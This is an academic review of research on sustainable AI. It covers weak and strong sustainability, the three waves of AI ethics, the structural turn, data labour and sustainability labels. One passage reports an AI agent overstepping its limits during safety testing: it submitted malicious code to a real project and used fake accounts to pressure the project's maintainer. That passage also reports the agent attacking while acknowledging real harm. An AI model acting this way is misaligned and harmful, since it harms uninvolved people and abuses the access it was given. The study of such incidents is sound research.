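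Bolte and colleagues interpret weak sustainability as a wish to maintain the growth-oriented economy, on the assumption that growth makes people better off, and strong sustainability as a wish to maintain ecosystems or parts of them. They endorse neither position. Each would also leave much undecided. Weak sustainability doesn't settle who should benefit, because the total is the same whether the gains go to one landowner or to the whole region, and strong sustainability requires a list of what is irreplaceable.

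Owe and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had identified the same gap in 2021. They regard sustainability as a property of systems over time, with no ethical content of its own. A sprinter's pace, for example, is unsustainable, but nobody thinks it wrong. In a summary under the same title, Owe (2021) adds that what people sustain can be "good, bad, or neutral". Owe and Baum therefore want anyone who appeals to sustainability to specify what should last and why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves. Of the 82 publications they reviewed, 74 gave no time scale and none stated a degree of effort. In 56, only human beings mattered for their own sake.

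Unlike the Bonn group, Owe and Baum answer their own questions. They argue that some non-human beings or ecosystems matter for their own sake, though they disagree with each other about which. They also argue that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, so the very distant future deserves great weight. They consider sustainability only a minimum, since a society that lived for ever at the edge of subsistence would be sustainable, and they prefer to make the future as good as possible. Because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, they conclude that civilisation must survive long enough to settle in space, and that AI should help it deal with threats such as global warming and pandemics.

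This supplies the missing standard but changes the result of an assessment. Owe and Baum would judge environmental threats by what they mean for the continuity of civilisation, rather than by their smaller-scale effects on people. Poisoned water near one mine would hardly count by that standard, although they allow that such harms may matter for other reasons. The Bonn authors hold that the people near the mine are among the first an assessor should hear. Both groups accept that sustainability needs an ethical foundation, but the foundation they choose affects which harms an assessment treats as most important.

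### Whether sustainable AI protects the status quo

Schütze uses Feenberg's philosophy to reach a more radical conclusion. He distinguishes AI as a technical tool, AI as a network of labour, minerals, data and corporate power, and AI as an ideology, the belief that more technology will solve social problems. Research on AI's environmental harms draws attention to the network, but he argues that the ideology quickly absorbs the criticism, because everyone can support ethical and green AI and people then stop asking whether they need it. He concludes that the idea of sustainable AI stabilises the existing economy.

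Schütze compares it to a story from Elizabeth Kolbert's *Under a White Sky*. Engineers reversed the flow of the Chicago River to serve the region's industrial development. The reversal later gave an invasive carp a route towards the Great Lakes, so the authorities electrified part of the water to keep the fish out. He sees the same pattern when people use AI to monitor forests that industry has damaged. Crop monitoring would also fit, since growing a single crop makes a farm more vulnerable to pests, which the software then helps the farmer control more precisely.

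The analogy is a good reason to look for causes before adopting a remedy, but it does not show that the remedy is useless. A damaged forest may need monitoring now, even if nobody should have damaged it. Schütze grants that AI may provide good solutions in water management, energy and transport, though with considerable social and environmental harm. Whether that harm is too great has to be judged case by case, and cannot be inferred from his history of data collection under capitalism. His conclusion goes further than Feenberg's account, in which the environmental movement has had large effects on industry and many of its demands are now standard engineering practice.

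Schütze's practical proposals are close to those of the Bonn authors. He wants people to ask why anyone plans a sustainable AI system, who benefits from it, and whether a social or political answer would be better. A desirability review would include these questions. But Bolte and colleagues still want sustainability to guide the answers, and their definition is open to his objection. The present economy is also a complex system, and on the weak view of sustainability it is the one to maintain. The definition allows a system to evolve but does not specify how much it can change before it counts as a different one. Replacing single-crop farming, for example, would require a reason to let a system end, and the paper discusses only reasons for keeping one.

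## Later work on structures, labour and economic costs

### The three waves of AI ethics

In 2022, Bolte and colleagues objected that AI ethics treats each system as a separate object. Two of them, Bolte and van Wynsberghe, used this objection to explain how the field has developed in *Sustainable AI and the third wave of AI ethics* (2025). They asked whether Sustainable AI is a new approach or just ordinary AI ethics applied to the environment. The article appeared online in 2024 and in print in April 2025.

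In 2021 van Wynsberghe divided AI ethics into three waves. The first discussed imagined future machines, such as a superintelligence far more capable than people. The second turned to practical faults in existing systems, such as biased training data and decisions that nobody can explain. The third was to deal with the environment. These waves differ only in topic, so the environment could be treated as just one more topic. Bolte and van Wynsberghe therefore required a new wave to differ from the previous one in principle as well. They rejected the alternative of sorting problems into short-term and long-term ones, because a present risk can have distant consequences and a distant risk may need attention now.

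In the lab's account, the second wave began when ethicists turned from speculating about AI to studying existing systems. The third begins when they analyse the structures around AI systems, including supply chains, labour markets and political institutions, rather than the systems in isolation. The lab calls this change the structural turn. The waves overlap, since people still work in all three ways.

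The description of the first wave as speculative quickly became outdated. A central worry of that wave was that capable AI systems would act against people in ways nobody had asked for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had done this during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

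Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly.

The incident caused no real-world harm, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The incident provides no evidence about superintelligence or human extinction, which remain forecasts. But researchers can now observe and measure unsanctioned action by AI agents, so ethicists can no longer dismiss the whole first wave as speculation. The boundary between the first two waves is also less clear than Bolte and van Wynsberghe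 thought, because Järviniemi and colleagues studied an old first-wave worry by testing existing models.

### Electric cars, biased software and power

Bolte and van Wynsberghe explain the structural approach with an electric car. The car's emissions depend on how power stations generate its electricity, though many people regard electric cars as the sustainable alternative to petrol cars. Suppose a car uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 900 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it causes 180 grams of emissions per kilometre, roughly as much as a petrol car. On a clean grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, it causes 10 grams per kilometre. Its battery also needs lithium, and mining it can poison water and land and subject miners to slave-like conditions.

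Bolte and van Wynsberghe concluded that an object can be sustainable only relative to the system it belongs to. This is slightly less strict than the 2022 paper, which had called the phrase "sustainable AI system" a misnomer at worst. The electric car example shows that design alone cannot determine whether an object is sustainable, but design still matters, since a car that needed half the electricity would halve the emissions on either grid.

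Bolte and van Wynsberghe also use "structural" to describe the study of power, and ask who benefits when regulators and the public look only at individual systems. They draw on several critics of the belief that technology can solve social problems. Benedetta Brevini, for example, observed that corporations with a history of opposing climate action have embraced this belief, which excuses the status quo. Peter Dauvergne warned of an environmentalism that reflects the interests of the rich and neglects the people most exposed to environmental damage. Bolte and van Wynsberghe cautiously infer that the isolationist view of AI may serve powerful actors.

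Companies may benefit from a narrow focus without having caused it. Bolte and van Wynsberghe cite the SustAIn team's report as an example of work that does not rethink AI in structural terms, but the team had practical reasons for its narrow focus.

Bolte and van Wynsberghe found the same turn in research on bias. Engineers who want fair hiring software usually define fairness statistically, for instance as inviting equal shares of men and women to interview, and adjust the data or the algorithm until the software meets that definition. Anna Lauren Hoffmann objected that this corrects the distribution of outcomes but neglects the social hierarchies that produce it. Ruha Benjamin pointed out that software can sort people along racial lines without any data on race, and that its apparent neutrality helps to justify a segregated workforce. Because such work predated the interest in AI's environmental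 impact, Bolte and van Wynsberghe concluded that Sustainable AI is only one part of the third wave.

They contrast people in the second wave, who rely on better design to change social structures, with people in the third, who rely on structural change to produce better design. An employer taking the second-wave approach would retrain the hiring software. Under the third-wave approach, a law might give employees a say in the hiring criteria, and developers would then have to build software to suit. The contrast helps in deciding where to intervene, but design and social structures influence each other. In the crop-monitoring case, a model small enough to run on a phone would make farmers less dependent on a cloud company, which would be a structural change brought about by design.

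*Planetary Health in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by a physician who heard van Wynsberghe present the distinction at a conference in Vienna, applies it to healthcare. Telemedicine saves patients travel, for example, but it increases digital energy use and may exclude people without reliable internet access. An article from the Prindle Institute connects the distinction with a warning about colonial patterns in research, in which data from poorer countries are used to train models in North America and Europe, and the results are then used to dictate how the poorer countries should use their land.

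### Miners, water and data workers

The structural turn covers much more than the environment, but the lab's work on Sustainable AI had mostly dealt with environmental harm. Waelen and van Wynsberghe criticise this focus, including in van Wynsberghe's own publications, in *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI* (2025). Her 2021 definition of Sustainable AI mentioned social justice, but the only costs of AI she discussed were environmental. In 2023 she and Falk argued that a project counts as AI for sustainability only if someone also investigates the sustainability of the AI system itself, but they again considered only environmental costs. Waelen and van Wynsberghe want both branches of Sustainable AI to include social and economic matters.

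Waelen and van Wynsberghe do not cite the 2022 paper on desirability, which is less open to this criticism because its idea of sustainability already included society and the economy. Its aim was to merge the three pillars, whereas Waelen and van Wynsberghe keep them and argue that each depends on the others.

Their evidence covers AI's life cycle from mining to disposal. Chips and batteries need minerals such as lithium, copper and gold, and miners risk accidents, stress and exposure to dust and toxins. Mining can contaminate or exhaust the drinking water of nearby communities, and chip production also depletes water. When farmers lose their water, the environmental damage also harms their livelihoods and the local economy.

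Waelen and van Wynsberghe cite studies of these harms that concern mining in general, including informal gold mining in Ghana. They do not estimate how much of the harm is due to AI rather than to other buyers of the same metals, such as carmakers and jewellers. Their claim that AI's supply chain involves such harm does not require an estimate, but someone deciding whether the benefits of another data centre justified the harm would need one.

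The connection with AI is more direct in data work. Before software can find weeds in a photograph, people must mark them in many pictures. Others rate a chatbot's answers to help developers improve it. Some of these workers have short-term contracts with outsourcing companies, and others find work through online platforms that pay them per task without employing them. Waelen and van Wynsberghe describe low wages, insecure jobs and a lack of legal protection. Their sources include a *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic, and a report on prisoners in Finland who labelled data.

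Waelen and van Wynsberghe cite Moritz Altenried's explanation of why the public seldom notices this labour. Many data workers work from home, scattered across the world and beyond the reach of many labour laws, and customers often assume that software has done the work. Working from home also attracts some people whom ordinary employers exclude, such as women with care duties or migrants still learning the language. Waelen and van Wynsberghe accept that the industry offers these people an opportunity but rightly deny that this excuses exploitation. An assessor still has to consider how each remedy would affect the workers. For example, a company could respond to the criticism by automating its labelling, which would end the bad conditions but also the workers' income from it.

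The problem has persisted through several generations of AI models. In August 2026, Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, still described data work as exploitative and the workers as struggling in precarious labour markets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) offers more practical advice than Waelen and van Wynsberghe, recommending ways to reduce the costs of AI's data that address where the data come from, who owns them and how sparingly developers use them.

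The economic pillar is the least developed part of Waelen and van Wynsberghe's argument. They mention that the AI industry can draw workers away from other industries and damage farming, and they blame many of AI's harms on the pursuit of profit. But they never define economic sustainability, and most of their economic examples concern low pay and insecurity, which could equally count as social harms.

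Waelen and van Wynsberghe also distinguish their approach from the three-pillar framework of Rohde and colleagues. They think that most of its social and economic criteria are too close to earlier AI ethics, and that only cultural sensitivity and working conditions touch on the problems that they themselves raise. Since the working conditions criterion already covers data labelling, the larger difference is in emphasis. Waelen and van Wynsberghe want the people who make AI possible to receive as much attention as its users, which they regard as part of the structural turn.

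Other recent work from the lab broadens the concept of sustainability further. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *artificial intelligence power and sustainability*, count biased decisions, surveillance and the microtargeting of voters among the ways AI is unsustainable. A concept this broad draws attention to many harms but is hard to use for choosing between conflicting aims.

### Repair and ideology

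Waelen and van Wynsberghe discuss remedies in terms of repair, an idea that Stone and van Wynsberghe had applied to AI in 2024. Stone and van Wynsberghe wanted both to transform AI's infrastructure to reduce its environmental impact and to correct the popular image of AI as something untouchable in "the cloud". Waelen and van Wynsberghe add that the image of AI as automation conceals human labour. For them, repair includes acknowledging this labour and changing the labour market so that workers receive better pay and protection.

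Waelen and van Wynsberghe treat decolonial criticism as a further kind of repair. They take decolonial critics' argument that AI upholds racial and colonial systems of oppression and extend it to AI ethics, where the most popular topics, such as privacy and transparency, mainly concern users in Western societies. They want ethicists and developers to recognise whose values have shaped AI and to include people from other intellectual traditions.

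Repair does not fit easily with an ethics of desirability, because people usually repair things they have already decided to keep. A company that paid its data labellers properly would produce its face-recognition system more fairly, but a city might still have no good reason to buy the system.

Waelen and van Wynsberghe return to that more basic question when they discuss ideology. They call AI ideological because cultural, political and economic agendas shape it and its products then reinforce their makers' values. People forget where these agendas came from and accept AI as a fact of life, a process the sociologist Simon Lindgren calls reification. Waelen and van Wynsberghe continue the desirability argument most directly when they insist that AI's development is "not an inevitable given". They compare AI to embryonic stem cell research, which some countries banned and others pursued,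 and ask what would have happened if some countries had declined to pursue certain AI methods.

Governments can refuse a line of research, but they need a reason. Opponents of stem cell research appealed to a belief about the moral status of the embryo, and countries where that belief had less influence decided differently. Waelen and van Wynsberghe offer no equally definite standard for AI. They call for social and global justice but leave solutions outside the scope of their article. An assessor can learn from them whose interests to include, but not how to weigh a labeller's wages against a village's water, or either against the benefits of the system.

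Some of their claims about ideology also need better evidence. They attribute the enormous revenues of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to exploited labour, but cite only a *Forbes* ranking of companies, which is evidence of how large the revenues are, not of how much they depend on cheap labour. Like Schütze, they distrust attempts to solve AI's problems with more AI, and they criticise the International Labour Organization for suggesting that AI could promote decent work in the AI industry.

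### A strict test for the word "sustainable"

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel propose a rule for deciding when an AI technology deserves to be called sustainable. They treat AI for sustainability as a matter of ends and the sustainability of AI as a matter of means, and assess each of these environmentally and socially. For the crop-monitoring service, their matrix would produce questions such as these:

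| Dimension | Ends: what the service achieves | Means: what the service requires |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Do farmers use less pesticide overall? | How much energy, mineral extraction and waste does it involve? |
| Social | Do farmers and farm workers live better? | Under what conditions do miners and data labellers work? |

A technology has "thick" sustainability only if it does well on every dimension that applies to it. If it does well on only some, it has "thin" sustainability, and Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel think nobody should call it sustainable overall. They applied the matrix to a large language model and found that it did not have thick sustainability. Its training used a great deal of energy, and it had no clear environmental purpose. Its developers had filtered out offensive words to make it safer, but the filter also removed the language of some subcultures. The origin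 of the training data was also doubtful.

Unlike the SustAIn criteria, this matrix has a rule for combining results. Success on one dimension cannot make up for failure on another. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel doubt that any current AI technology would pass, partly because economic growth tends to cancel out efficiency gains. A farmer choosing between two services that both fail could not tell from the verdict which is better. Such a strict rule makes sense for a label, since its purpose is to stop companies from using sustainability as advertising. It is less useful for deciding what to build, because the matrix does not compare an AI system with alternatives such as crop rotation.

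### What other researchers propose

In *The ethics in sustainable AI*, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers in many disciplines write about AI's environmental impact. They searched the academic database Scopus on 4 March 2024, screened 742 English-language results and selected 92 for close analysis. Of these, 88 framed the impact as a climate change problem, 22 discussed materials or electronic waste, and only 5 mentioned water. Two concentrated on the use of AI, 38 on its training and 49 on both.

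The 92 papers contained 150 proposed solutions. The largest group was technical fixes, with 65 proposals, 47 of them for more efficient software. Another 35 concerned transparency, often through tools that measure a model's emissions. Developers accounted for 73 of the 127 mentions of who should take responsibility, and policymakers for 17. Only 17 papers referred explicitly to an ethical principle or concept. Kudina and colleagues criticise this reliance on technical remedies because it leaves social norms and political power unchanged and pushes aside the question of whether an AI application is needed.

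These results are hard to reconcile with Waelen and van Wynsberghe's claim of a growing consensus that ethicists and policymakers should address all the socio-economic costs of AI's infrastructure, but they do not refute it, because Kudina and colleagues looked only for work on the environment. They excluded most of the 22 papers they found from philosophy and the social sciences because these dealt with other aspects of sustainability. Their review therefore cannot show how much researchers study miners or data workers. The field has also grown quickly. The same search returned 761 documents in March 2024 and 2,144 in September 2025, though Kudina and colleagues expect that most of these would be irrelevant to their study.

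The 2022 paper by Bolte and colleagues is one of five in this collection that mention water, and one of only three that consider not developing an AI system at all. Kudina and colleagues connect this option with the paper's ethics of desirability. Van Wynsberghe co-wrote both this paper and, with Robbins, another of the three. In the third, Richie asks whether every available healthcare technology is medically necessary. Hardly anyone in this sample outside van Wynsberghe's group, therefore, advocated the option of not building a system. Kudina and colleagues want more researchers to ask such questions, but observe that most of the philosophical papers, including the one from 2022, offer only general directions. They recommend that ethicists work with developers on the conflicts that arise in particular applications, while continuing to study the larger structures.
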